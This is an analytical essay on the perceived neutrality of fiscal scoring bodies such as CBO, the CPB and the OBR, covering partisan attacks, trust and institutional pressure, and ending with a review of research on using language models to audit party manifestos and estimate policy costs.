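Republicans argued that keeping tax rates where they were was not a tax cut. A household that paid the same rate in 2026 as in 2025 would not feel any richer, but it would have noticed if the 2017 cuts had ended. OMB takes this view in its report, arguing that the legal baseline does not properly represent the outlook under current policy. Supporters' best argument is probably that the usual rules are inconsistent. CBO already assumes that certain spending programmes continue after their expiry dates, so a temporary tax cut usually faces a stricter test than a temporary benefit.

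Opponents replied that the 2017 cuts had fitted within the limits only because they were due to end. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, called the Republican reasoning "bullshit". Some House Republicans were uneasy too, and a statement in Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025) warned that the Senate's plan "sets a dangerous precedent". The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Senate Should Not Undermine Budget Rules to Pass Tax Cuts* estimated that the new baseline would obscure nearly $4 trillion of borrowing in the first decade and could allow up to $33 trillion more over the next two decades without technically breaking the Byrd rule.

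A current-policy baseline is often the better forecast because governments tend to extend popular measures, as with Britain's fuel duty. But scores are also a record of what Congress has chosen to spend, and that record is wrong if the method changes halfway through. The opponents therefore have the stronger case about 2025, though the Republicans were right that nobody expected the cuts to end.

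Current policy is also open to interpretation. OMB's report puts the law's savings at $1.4 trillion, nearly four times what CBO found against a current-policy baseline. OMB's estimate covers an extra year, but that explains only about a quarter of the gap. The report must also include the legally required count, in which the law adds about $4.4 trillion to deficits by 2035.

CBO and JCT kept publishing the higher, current-law cost, so voters could still see it. *Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' projected to add a big, unbeautiful $3.4 trillion* (Mascaro, 2026) was still using that figure more than a year later. The Senate had changed the number used under its rules without changing the one that most people read. Dutch costings have influence only through the public, so a Dutch party would have gained little from the same manoeuvre.

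### Counting economic growth

Republicans also argued that the law would cost less than either score because it would make the economy grow faster. Estimates that include such effects are called dynamic scores. House rules require CBO and JCT to produce one for major bills where practicable, and they did for the version the House passed in May 2025.

The conventional score of that version was $2.4 trillion. The staff estimated that a stronger economy would recover $85 billion of this, or less than 4%. But the extra borrowing would raise interest rates and add $441 billion to the cost of the existing debt, Fortune (2025) reported. The dynamic score was therefore worse for the bill, at $2.8 trillion, although advocates of dynamic scoring often talk as if growth were the only economic effect that matters.

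Either party can argue for dynamic scores. A tax cut may encourage investment, and skilled immigration also enlarges the economy. Sarin criticises the usual methods for neglecting this effect of immigration. If a policy produces growth, leaving that growth out makes the estimate less accurate.

Small changes in the assumed growth rate have a large effect on projected deficits. *Playing By the (Budget) Rules*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, calculates that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year reduces deficits by roughly $300 billion over ten years. At that rate, covering the $3.4 trillion cost of the 2025 law would take more than one extra percentage point of growth every year, or somewhat less in today's larger economy. Trump's 2019 budget assumed growth of about 3% a year when most forecasters expected about 2%. The committee found that this assumption alone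 lowered projected 2028 debt by 18% of GDP.

European governments have used optimistic growth forecasts to similar effect. Dynamic scoring is much safer when independent staff make the estimate and publish it next to the conventional one, as CBO and JCT did in 2025.

### The baseline since 2025

The Senate has needed a special tax baseline less since the law passed. The 2017 cuts are now permanent, so the current-law and current-policy baselines are largely the same for them. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* describes the budget resolution that the Senate adopted in April 2026 to start another round of reconciliation. Republicans used that round for new spending on border security and immigration enforcement, not to extend tax cuts.

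Plans for the 2027 budget have so far used ordinary revenue figures. The Senate's resolution uses the revenue levels in CBO's February 2026 baseline and would allow up to $150 billion of new borrowing, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *What's in the Senate's FY 2027 Budget Resolution?* A separate resolution from Senator Rand Paul, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lists revenue changes of $0 and does not mention current policy. In August, Senate Republicans postponed the budget for their next reconciliation package until the autumn (Roll Call, *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026).

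But the Senate has not reversed its decision that the Budget Committee's chairman may set the baseline, and a chairman from either party could use that power. The next obvious opportunity is the end of 2028, when the tax breaks for tips and overtime expire. Congress paid for only a few years of them in 2025. If the chairman then treats them as current policy, an extension will be scored as costing nothing.

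## Whether scorers are still seen as neutral

Senate Republicans got around CBO's figure for the 2025 tax law by changing the baseline. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the office itself "partisan and political". According to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a 'Partisan' Institution That Can't Be Trusted*, her main evidence was that no CBO employee had donated to a Republican since 2000, while many had donated to Democrats.

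The public and the parties can lose trust in an accurate scorer if politicians accuse it of bias often enough, and they can keep trusting a biased one if nobody checks it. There is little evidence that CBO or the CPB favours a party, but politicians on the left and the right have often accused them of it. Trust in them is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have asked the public the same question about either body over many years.

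### CBO's record of errors

An unbiased forecaster still makes mistakes, but they should go in both directions and not keep helping one party. Every year CBO staff compare their deficit projections with the actual deficits, after adjusting for laws Congress passed in the meantime. The table combines results from CBO for 2023, CBO (2025) for 2024 and CBO (2026) for 2025.

| Fiscal year | Date of projection | Actual deficit compared with projection, % of GDP |
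|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May 2022 | 3.9 larger |
| 2024 | May 2023 | 1.1 larger |
| 2025 | June 2024 | 0.7 smaller |

The average miss in either direction since 1985 is 1.1% of GDP, so the 2023 miss was exceptionally large and the other two were ordinary. CBO was too optimistic in two years under a Democratic president and too pessimistic in a year that fell mostly under Donald Trump, and a suspicious Republican could read this as bias. But the staff made the 2025 projection five months before the election, when they couldn't know who would win.

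Much of the 2025 error also came from a rule requiring CBO staff to assume that tariffs stay as they are. They therefore expected $76 billion in customs duties, but Trump raised tariffs and the duties brought in $195 billion. Excluding customs duties, the deficit was $95 billion (0.3% of GDP) smaller than projected.

In an opinion piece on the same review, RealClearMarkets (2026) told members of Congress to be very skeptical because CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong", which is true of every forecaster. The piece lists underestimates of corporate tax receipts of 25% in 2022, 10% in 2024 and 9% in 2025, but two of the three are smaller than CBO's average miss on that tax, which is 18%. The stronger complaint is that all three were underestimates, although CBO overestimated total revenue by 11% in 2023.

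These reviews are less useful for judging the scores of particular bills. A score estimates the difference between the budget with a law and the budget without it, and only one of those budgets happens. Errors in scores affect the annual figures, but so do recessions, stock market booms and court rulings. A small, steady bias in CBO's scores could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

### What CBO's accusers say

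Conservative groups have mostly tried to show that CBO is biased by pointing to the politics of its staff. Fox News reported a count by the American Accountability Foundation, which found that 26 of the 32 people in CBO's health analysis division were registered Democrats, Democratic donors or voters in Democratic primaries. The group put this at 84%, but 26 of 32 is 81%. The division matters because CBO's health estimates are often the most damaging part of a score. For example, CBO expected the 2025 law to leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034.

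A lopsided staff is a reason to check the estimates, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. CBO's director in 2025, Phillip Swagel, had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury. Some earlier CBO estimates suited Republicans, such as the one that put the cost of Bush's Medicare drug benefit well below the administration's own figure.

Another conservative group, the Foundation for Government Accountability, argues that CBO's past errors have tended to help Democrats' proposals, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The direction of past errors is the right kind of evidence, but a critic's list can't settle whether CBO is neutral unless it also counts errors that helped Republicans.

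Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, accused CBO of gimmickry that hid $1.4 trillion of deficit reduction in the 2025 bill, The Washington Times (2025) reported. His complaint is about the baseline, which Congress's rules determine.

Democrats have attacked CBO too. In 2021 Bernie Sanders, then chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, disputed its estimate that a $15 minimum wage would add $54 billion to deficits. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, recalled a senator telling an earlier director, "You are not God", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a British parliamentary hearing.

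Sarin makes the more developed criticism from the left, blaming Congress's rules rather than the staff. Sarin writes that scoring can be "neutral in its inputs without being neutral in its outputs". For example, the score for a larger child tax credit includes its cost but not the number of children it lifts out of poverty. Congress could fix this by asking for more measures, but not by replacing the staff.

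### What polls can show about trust in CBO

Polls offer only indirect evidence. The closest is from March 2017, just after CBO estimated that a Republican health bill could leave up to 24 million more people uninsured. YouGov's *While one-third of US adults believe that most or all government figures* reported that Republicans expected fewer people to lose coverage than CBO did, while Democrats expected more, so neither party's voters simply accepted the estimate. It may still have had a little influence, because the share of Americans who thought the existing law covered more people than the Republican bill rose from 37% to 42% within a week.

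A similar gap appeared in June 2025, after CBO projected that the tax bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view the GOP's budget and tax bill* (2025) found that 71% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans thought the bill would increase the deficit. Many respondents had probably never heard of CBO's estimate, so the gap reflects beliefs about the bill rather than trust in CBO.

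Trust in government generally depends on who is in office. Republicans' trust in the federal government quadrupled within a year of Trump's return, according to surveys by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes better government (Government Executive, 2025). The same kind of shift has happened under presidents of both parties since the 1960s (Partnership for Public Service, *Trust in government remains low*, 2025).

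| Share agreeing | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the federal government, 2024 | 39% | 10% |
| Trust the federal government, 2025 | 31% | 42% |
| Expect the tax bill to increase the deficit, 2025 | 71% | 33% |
| View the National Weather Service favourably, 2025 | 81% | 75% |

The last row, from *Partisanship Reshaping Trust in Federal Institutions* (2025), a summary of Pew's findings, shows that a technical agency can keep the trust of both parties, although a weather forecast seldom decides whether a party can pass its main bill.

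Pollsters would also struggle to reconstruct a trend from old surveys about government agencies. Pew Research Center (2025) warns that its web surveys since 2023 are not comparable with its earlier telephone surveys, partly because people online can choose "Not sure".

### Why Congress has kept CBO

CBO has lasted half a century although presidents and congressional leaders of both parties have resented its figures. The most likely reason is that each party expects to need it. The president has his own budget office, so without CBO the party that doesn't hold the White House would have to rely on its opponent's numbers. Elmendorf told the British MPs that CBO staff work for both the majority and the minority, whether or not a bill is likely to pass. In June 2025, for instance, CBO sent the Senate Budget Committee's senior Democrat the letter showing what the tax cuts cost against current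 law.

Republicans had spent much of the previous four years criticising Joe Biden over the national debt, according to AP's *What is the CBO?* (2025). A party that abolished CBO while in power would lose a weapon it had recently used and would probably want again.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Congress's budget rules also depend on CBO's estimates, so abolishing the office would mean rewriting them. And a majority that can change the baseline, as the Senate majority did in 2025, has less reason to abolish CBO.

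The choice of director is an easier target. The current four-year term ends on 3 January 2027, just as Democrats take control of both houses, whose leaders appoint the director. CBO would be more vulnerable if Republicans concluded that the next director was on the Democrats' side.

### The case against the CPB's models

Laura van Geest, the CPB's former director, told the same hearing that Dutch politicians compare the bureau's costing to a football match against Germany. A party can lose votes through the costing but hardly ever wins any. Politicians on both sides therefore have reason to complain, and three of their complaints deserve separate answers.

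**Assumptions that favour one side.** The economist Eduard Bomhoff, briefly health minister for the LPF in 2002, set out the right's case in *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA* (2025), two months before the 2025 costing. He says the CPB gives every party the same underlying growth trend, whatever its plans would do to business confidence or energy prices. One example is JA21's proposal to make employers pay sick workers for one year instead of two. The CPB counted €300 million less in costs for employers and €300 million more in benefits, but nothing for firms becoming more willing to hire. Bomhoff argues that the bureau's model misses risks that GroenLinks-PvdA's plans create, but he doesn't accuse the bureau of ideological bias.

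Bomhoff estimates that growth 0.3 points lower each year would force a left-wing government to find an extra €14 billion over its term. The sum is about right if it means the total revenue lost over four years, but Bomhoff doesn't explain where the 0.3 comes from. The OBR doesn't cost manifestos, although Bomhoff's essay holds it up as a model for estimating a different trend for each one. Van Geest, who led an external review of the OBR, advised against starting to cost them.

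The CPB does not treat all plans as equal for the economy either. It includes the effects of taxes and benefits on how much people work, and in October 2025 that counted against JA21, one of the parties Bomhoff thought the bureau was treating unfairly. The complaint still has some force on investment and productivity, because the CPB is most reluctant to count those effects.

Parties that want to spend more on schools run into the same reluctance. Van Geest said that politicians often ask why investing in education doesn't earn them "growth points". She answered that it probably does help growth, but researchers can't yet say by how much, so a party should not invest in schools just to get a better growth figure. Research on how taxes affect people's willingness to work is much stronger. A party can therefore get credit for the extra jobs from a tax cut, but little or no credit for better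 schools.

The CPB counts what research can measure. This rule is defensible and applies to everyone, but it helps some plans more than others, much as Sarin says of American scoring. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the bureau is neutral, because its model could be leaving out something important to each of them. The net effect on any one party is unknown.

Elmendorf described a related problem at CBO, which usually estimates effects on economic growth only for large bills, so an infrastructure plan just below the threshold gets no credit for growth while a slightly bigger one gets some. The OBR also has a threshold, crediting a measure only if it changes the economy's capacity by at least 0.1% within five years. Dropping the threshold would mean publishing effects that are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the forecast.

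**False precision.** Critics say that a figure such as 0.3% suggests more knowledge than economists have. CPB economists partly agree, and tell readers to look at the direction and relative size of the differences between parties. Van Geest said that the bureau had used arrows instead of decimals for some results in the most recent costing, and that parties soon learned how small a change would turn an arrow upwards. Rounding makes a number look less exact, but it also creates a threshold that parties can aim for. For the same reason, Van Geest and Elmendorf rejected traffic-light ratings for British budgets and preferred to publish the number with its range of uncertainty.

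When the left-wing party BIJ1 refused to be costed, it objected that the process narrows political choice. Edwin van de Haar, then the CPB's head of communications, described the bureau's influence in similar terms in 2015, but he approved of it. He wrote that the bureau's work extended to setting policy agendas and targets. The bureau also publishes booklets of "promising policies", which list measures and their likely effects, and parties pick from them when they write their plans.

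Van Geest replied that the staff take care to include something for every type of party. This keeps the menu balanced, but the bureau still writes it, and measures that economists haven't studied are less likely to appear. However, Bolhuis found that costed plans have not become more alike.

No survey seems to have tracked the Dutch public's trust in the CPB. The nearest substitute is parties' participation in its scoring, which declined after 2017 and then partly recovered, though parties may also stay out for reasons unrelated to trust.

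### Scorers under pressure from governments

Van Geest told the MPs that firing the head of a scoring office is less dangerous than underfunding the office, because everyone notices a dismissal. An underfunded office does worse work, loses its reputation, and then has few defenders.

Hungary created an independent Fiscal Council after the financial crisis of 2008. *Don't abolish the OBR* (Eaton, 2026) notes that scrapping it was one of Viktor Orbán's first acts in power. In late 2010, after the council had criticised the government's budget, the government withdrew the council's funding and its expert staff lost their jobs. A new council kept the name but consists of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the president. It has more formal power than the old one because it can veto a budget, but it has hardly any staff of its own to assess whether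 it should.

Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats and could expect to govern for a long time. American parties regularly lose power, so they have a much stronger reason to keep a scorer that will help them in opposition.

In Canada the trouble came from a vacancy. Yves Giroux's term as parliamentary budget officer ended in September 2025, and Lewis (2026) asks why the government took so long to nominate a successor in *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal*. Jason Jacques served as interim officer for six months. When his term ended at the start of March 2026, the office could not publish reports or accept new requests from members of parliament, according to the local news site paNOW.

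In April, MPs approved Annette Ryan, a senior civil servant, as parliamentary budget officer by 164 votes to 153, with the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois against (Narcity, *MPs approve Annette Ryan as next PBO*, 2026). According to The Canadian Press (2026), the Conservatives wanted to keep Jacques, and Ryan had said she would leave "stark language" to parliamentarians. A party-line vote is a bad start for a neutral official, but Ryan has since criticized the government that nominated her. In September she called some of the spending definitions in its new budget framework inconsistent and contradictory (The Canadian Press, *Definitions in Ottawa's budget framework are inconsistent*, 2026). A month later, just before the budget, she raised concerns about federal debt (Van Dyk, *'Something to worry about'*, 2026).

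**Britain.** People on both the left and the right have called for the OBR to be abolished or reformed. Nigel Farage, whose right-wing party Reform UK hopes to form the next government, questioned the need for it in January 2026, but the party's economic spokesman, Robert Jenrick, ruled out abolition a month later. On the left, the Labour MP Louise Haigh listed the OBR among the "unelected institutions" that limit what governments can do, and the Trades Union Congress called it a "straitjacket" on growth. Uhlig reports in *Reeves urged to replace 'not fit for purpose' OBR* that the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, wants "wholesale reform".

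These critics mostly regard the OBR as too gloomy or too powerful. Eaton points out that its forecasts have tended to be too optimistic, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about gloom. On its power, a House of Lords committee noted in April 2026 that ministers are free to adopt a policy even if the OBR scores it badly (House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*). Van Geest said that people she interviewed for her review told her privately that the OBR was impartial, while the press described it as the body that left ministers no room.

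She thinks the British system invites this blame. The OBR writes the government's official budget forecast and also judges whether ministers are meeting their own targets. The Netherlands divides this work, so no single body is responsible for an unwelcome number. The CPB supplies the economic forecast, the finance ministry uses it to make its own budget projection, and the Raad van State judges whether the rules have been kept. Elmendorf added that making its own tax estimates would make the OBR look more independent, even if they were no better than the government's.

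The OBR also lost its chair. Richard Hughes resigned on 1 December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to one of its reports. The Treasury didn't start recruiting a successor until 20 February (Treasury Committee, 2026) and took more than six months to nominate one. MPs approved the economist Jonathan Haskel in July. Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) explains that by law MPs must consent to the appointment or dismissal of the OBR's leaders. But when an MP asked what would stop a chancellor from cutting the OBR's budget, van Geest could only cite her review's advice that the chancellor should tell the committee first.

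MPs on the Treasury Committee, who come from three parties, rejected any fundamental change to the OBR in September and urged ministers not to blame it for hard decisions (*Don't shoot the messenger*, 2026). Governments also have a financial reason to leave the OBR alone, since research cited in *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) suggests that independent fiscal bodies reduce what governments pay to borrow.

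In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of his budget office, to head the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for 15 years. The GAO audits federal spending and doesn't score bills. It has found that the administration repeatedly broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved, and it can sue. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Democrats call the nomination an attempt to avoid oversight. If the nomination succeeds, later presidents may see the top jobs at other neutral bodies as posts for their allies.

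### Fact-checkers and Meta

Republicans distrust fact-checkers more than Democrats do. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. The gap was already wide before the disputes over Covid and the 2020 election, though one survey can't show whether it is growing.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would stop paying independent fact-checkers to review posts in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users, as X does. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased".

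Uneven verdicts alone can't show whether a fact-checker is biased. If one party's politicians make more false statements, a fair checker will find against them more often, as Pagella Politica did with right-wing and populist MPs in the Italian experiment. But fact-checkers usually choose which statements to check instead of drawing them at random, so uneven verdicts could also come from biased selection.

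Meta's decision also showed that fact-checkers, unlike CBO, depended on a company that could drop them when its political interests changed. No party had a strong reason to defend them, since Republicans distrusted them and Democrats had no control over Meta's budget.

### Long use, high stakes or polarisation

Nobody has measured trust in scorers consistently, so it may not have fallen at all. If it has, long use is probably the weakest explanation. Parties learn a scorer's rules over time and make more expert complaints, but CBO has survived for fifty years, while Hungary's council lasted about two.

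Polarisation explains more of the evidence from America than from Britain, where politicians on the left and the right attack the same body. American voters trust government more when their party holds the presidency, and their beliefs about a bill's cost follow their party's. But polarisation can't easily explain why Republicans still like the Weather Service.

High stakes seem to best explain the timing of the attacks. The White House attacked CBO when a $2.4 trillion estimate threatened the president's main bill, and the arguments over the OBR grew when chancellors left themselves little room under their own fiscal rules. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, has also said that the OBR's forecasts matter more when governments run "razor-thin margins".

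Polarisation and stakes probably work together. An unwelcome estimate gives politicians a reason to attack the scorer, and polarisation makes their supporters more willing to believe the attack. If so, a government could partly protect its scorer by leaving a larger margin in its budget, so that a small change in a forecast no longer forces it to raise taxes or cut benefits.

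## What AI systems can check in a political programme

Human scorers work slowly, and governments can leave them short of staff. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read every manifesto in an election within a day, so there is a case for giving them part of the job. They are good at working out a party's positions from its manifesto, but less reliable when the text is vague or contradicts itself. There is little evidence on whether they can estimate what a programme would cost.

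An AI auditor is an AI system that checks political programmes or statements and reports a verdict. This involves several tasks, only some of which have an answer that everybody would accept. Suppose a party promises to hire 5,000 more nurses by 2030.

| Task | Question about the promise | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the commitment | Does the programme give a number and a date? | The text |
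| Find contradictions | Does another chapter freeze hospital budgets? | The text, plus a judgement about whether the two plans are compatible |
| Match it to funding | Which saving or tax pays for it, and is that enough? | The text for the source of the money, a baseline for the amount |
| Compare it with the record | Did the party vote against hiring nurses last year? | Voting records, plus a judgement about whether circumstances have changed |
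| Estimate the cost | How much would the nurses add to spending in 2030? | Pay data, a baseline and assumptions about recruitment |
| Judge truth | Has the number of nurses fallen, as the party says? | Official statistics, if they exist |

If a nurse costs €70,000 a year, a promise to hire 5,000 nurses costs €350 million a year. If hospitals would have hired half of these nurses anyway, it costs €175 million. An AI model could calculate both figures correctly, but someone would still have to decide what to assume about how many nurses hospitals would have hired without the promise.

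### Reading a manifesto

*Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) used 235 manifestos in 21 languages to place parties on six issues: the economy, social policy, immigration, European integration, the environment and decentralisation. For each issue, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a short English summary of what the manifesto said. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or gave no score if a summary contained too little information. The researchers ran the procedure twice, the second time with worked examples in the instructions, and averaged up to 18 scores for each party and issue.

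They compared these averages with surveys in which specialists on a country's politics place its parties on the same issues. For most issues the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. When the researchers split the specialists in one survey into two random groups, the groups' averages usually correlated at about 0.90, so the models agreed with the specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with each other. In a later summary, Benoit and colleagues report that a repeat three months later correlated above 0.95 with the original, and that three models anyone can download gave consistent results. Hand-coding thousands of manifestos took political scientists decades and millions of dollars, but Benoit and colleagues estimate that a similar analysis now takes days and costs hundreds.

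The method did worst on decentralisation. Specialists think parties differ widely on how much power to give regions and local councils, but nearly every manifesto favours decentralisation. The environment showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The models seem to have read the manifestos correctly, but parties left their unpopular positions out. An auditor that reads only manifestos would therefore miss the kind of dishonesty that voters might most want it to find.

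The models also differed when a manifesto didn't mention an issue. GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the party's general ideology, while the other two more often left the score blank. Inference may be useful to a political scientist who wants complete data, but in an audit it would credit a party with a commitment it never made, so a blank is better. A blank can also mean that the model overlooked something, though. When the models scored the full text directly instead of using summaries, they left many more blanks.

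A score from 1 to 7 contains much less detail than a list of commitments. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a more specific procedure. One AI model converted the 2024 manifestos of 15 parties in the United Kingdom to text, and another, GPT-4.1 Mini, inferred each party's stance on individual policy questions from the most relevant paragraphs. Voters can use this to find out whether a party supports a measure, but an audit also needs the amount, the date and who pays. CPB staff get many of those details only by asking the party.

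Earlier models gave much less encouraging results. *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions* (Caliskan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 84 manifestos from Germany, Britain and the United States. On average, the models made left-wing and right-wing manifestos look 73.64% less extreme than human coding did. In a 2024 draft, Caliskan and colleagues explain that the models saw each sentence without the ones around it. In one manifesto, the party admitted that it had not cut net migration to the tens of thousands a year. The human coder classed this as opposition to the European Union, presumably because of the context, but the model found no suitable category.

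The human codes aren't always right, as the draft acknowledges. One coder gave no category to "We have cut Income Tax for over 26 million people". Benoit and colleagues' result is the better guide to what models can do now, because they used newer models and let them read whole documents. Human benchmarks still take a lot of work, which limits the countries and parties for which anyone can test an AI auditor. For 18 British manifestos, four to six political scientists coded each of 18,263 sentences, according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026).

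### Text and memory

Models do much worse when they have to rely on what they learned in training. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea without showing them any manifestos, and scored the answers against the share of each party's manifesto devoted to an issue. The models correctly identified which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. When asked how strongly one party emphasised an issue, on a four-level scale, they were right only 22% of the time, whereas answering "not a stated priority" to every question would have scored 38%.

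Accuracy rose to 96% when the question included the correct levels for all four parties. This shows that the models understood the scale, but not whether they could have worked out the levels from the manifestos.

The models also differed in how often they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet declined 54% of the placement questions and was off by two or more levels on only 3%. The other six declined at most 15% and were that far off on 24–44%. When answering from memory, most of these models would quite often give voters confident but badly wrong answers about a party.

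### Finding contradictions

*Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025) tests whether models can tell when two political statements conflict. Its dataset has 698 pairs of short statements, mostly from voting guides in Germany and Switzerland, and at least five people labelled each pair. Some pairs contradict each other directly. In others, a reader needs to know some facts to see the conflict, for example when one statement promises extensive social benefits and the other promises to lower all taxes. In the rest, the values clash, for example when a party votes for stricter data privacy and also plans very precise targeted advertising.

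The table shows how well models and people predicted the majority's label. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The ceiling estimates how well a new group of people would reproduce the original majority's answers.

| | Any inconsistency | Direct contradiction | Conflict given the facts | Clash of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
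| One person | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The models detected inconsistencies as well as one person did, and both were poor at identifying the type. Newer models would probably score higher, but people often disagree about what counts as inconsistent. Their agreement on whether a pair was consistent, inconsistent or unrelated was only 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A party accused of contradicting itself could therefore often find reasonable people who think it hasn't.

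Most pairs of promises in a real programme don't conflict, whereas 69% of the pairs in the test were inconsistent. A programme with 500 commitments contains 124,750 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 1,250 false alarms. Sagimbayeva and colleagues suggest sorting statements by topic first. With 20 topics of 25 commitments each, only 6,000 pairs remain, and the same error rate produces 60 false alarms. However, the checker would then miss conflicts between topics, such as a tax cut in one chapter and new spending in another.

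Models may also miss contradictions they aren't asked to look for. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models short passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked where each party stood. They then made the evidence worse in various ways. Other AI models graded the answers on accuracy, neutrality and appropriate certainty.

| Evidence the model received (German election) | Average score |
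|---|---|
| A clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| Two passages that contradict each other | 80% |

When passages in the German test contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often adopted whichever came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned both but covered neither fully. When passages were vague, only 61% of the answers made the limits of the evidence clear, and about a quarter added claims that the passage didn't support. Scores were higher in the Dutch test, where the models didn't favour the first passage.

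No people checked the grades in Peters and colleagues' study, and a model explicitly told to look for contradictions would probably find more of them. Still, the models often replaced vague promises with clear ones, and vagueness is one of the main things an audit should report. The models also softened the parties' language, which could make a radical plan look more moderate than it was.

### Matching promises to funding

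Models could take over some of the bookkeeping that CPB staff do. A model could list every promise that costs money, look for a tax or saving to cover it, and flag any saving that the party counts twice. A reader can check each finding against the text. Ordinary software should then add up the figures.

Whether the money is enough is harder to judge. Sagimbayeva and colleagues point out that a government could pay for benefits by borrowing, so promising more benefits and lower taxes isn't strictly contradictory. An auditor needs amounts before it can call the plan unfunded, and many manifestos don't give any. The auditor then has to decide how much of a vague saving to count. The CPB caps the amount, and it publishes and defends its caps. If a model decided case by case, its answer might change with the wording of the question, and parties would have no rule to challenge.

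### Comparing promises with the record

The German Greens said on their website that they rejected sending arms to war zones, but their leader later defended arms deliveries to Ukraine. The far-right AfD called for fewer subsidies in its manifesto, but on Instagram it called for doubling a fuel refund for farmers. Sagimbayeva and colleagues cite both as examples of inconsistency. A model can compare such statements, but it can't determine whether the change was dishonest. The Greens changed their position after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which was a good reason to reconsider.

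A Greek research project compared ministers' promises with laws. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, collected the transcripts of 233 parliamentary sessions in 2025 and the texts of the laws that members discussed most. For each of three of these laws, they took three promises from ministers' speeches and used the model Llama 3.3 to look for them in the law. It classified two promises as fulfilled, two as contradicted and five as deferred, which means the law leaves the details to a later ministerial decision.

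Nine promises are too few to support conclusions about Greek politics, and legal experts have not yet checked the model's verdicts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis expect some errors, such as standard legal phrases being mistaken for loopholes. A deferred promise may also have been kept since, which can't be checked by reading the law alone. The three laws date from 2016 to 2021 and the transcripts from 2025, so some of the "promises" may be ministers' later descriptions of existing laws.

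Benoit and colleagues also applied their method to 23 coalition agreements, so comparisons like Bolhuis's could take much less work. They judged the results partly by whether a coalition's position fell within the range of its member parties' positions, as theories of coalition bargaining predict. Model estimates met this test more often than hand-coded ones. But a coalition's position can fall outside that range, as the Dutch coalition's did on household taxes in 2026. Voters most need to know about such departures, and a checker that expected compromise would treat them as reading errors.

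### Estimating costs

Estimating the cost of a tax or benefit change usually begins with applying the rules to individual households. Column Tax's *TaxCalcBench* (July 2025) found that the best models got fewer than a third of 51 fairly simple American tax returns right, even though they were given all the necessary information.

By late 2026 the best models were much better at this. *TaxLab*, from the research group DAPLab at Columbia University, uses 55 invented taxpayers whose returns an accountant has reviewed. The model has to complete each return and ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64% of the returns, and Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right on 82%. The two tests differ, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but TaxLab looks harder.

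The remaining errors are not random. Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes on the deduction for medical and dental costs at more than five times its average rate. Such patterns matter more for a costing than for a single return, because a mistake that a model makes every time adds up over millions of households, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

Models also have difficulty with questions about benefits. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests them on 459 scenarios about American food assistance, and the best model scored 77% in October 2026. In a June round, twelve models averaged 28% when they had to answer immediately without looking anything up. The average rose to 33% with web search, 53% when they could ask follow-up questions, and 58% with both. The models did worst when the answer depended on local procedures, recent changes in the law or several rules at once. A new party proposal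 is always a recent change and usually affects several rules. The gain from follow-up questions suggests, by analogy, that an AI auditor would do better if it could question the party, as CPB staff do.

Ordinary software can do the calculations, so a language model doesn't have to. PolicyEngine, an American project, has written tax and benefit rules into software that calculates what a household would pay or receive. Its AI feature then explains the results in plain language, according to the Digital Government Hub. Anyone can inspect the rules and repeat the calculation. The explanation can still be wrong, but readers can check it against the numbers.

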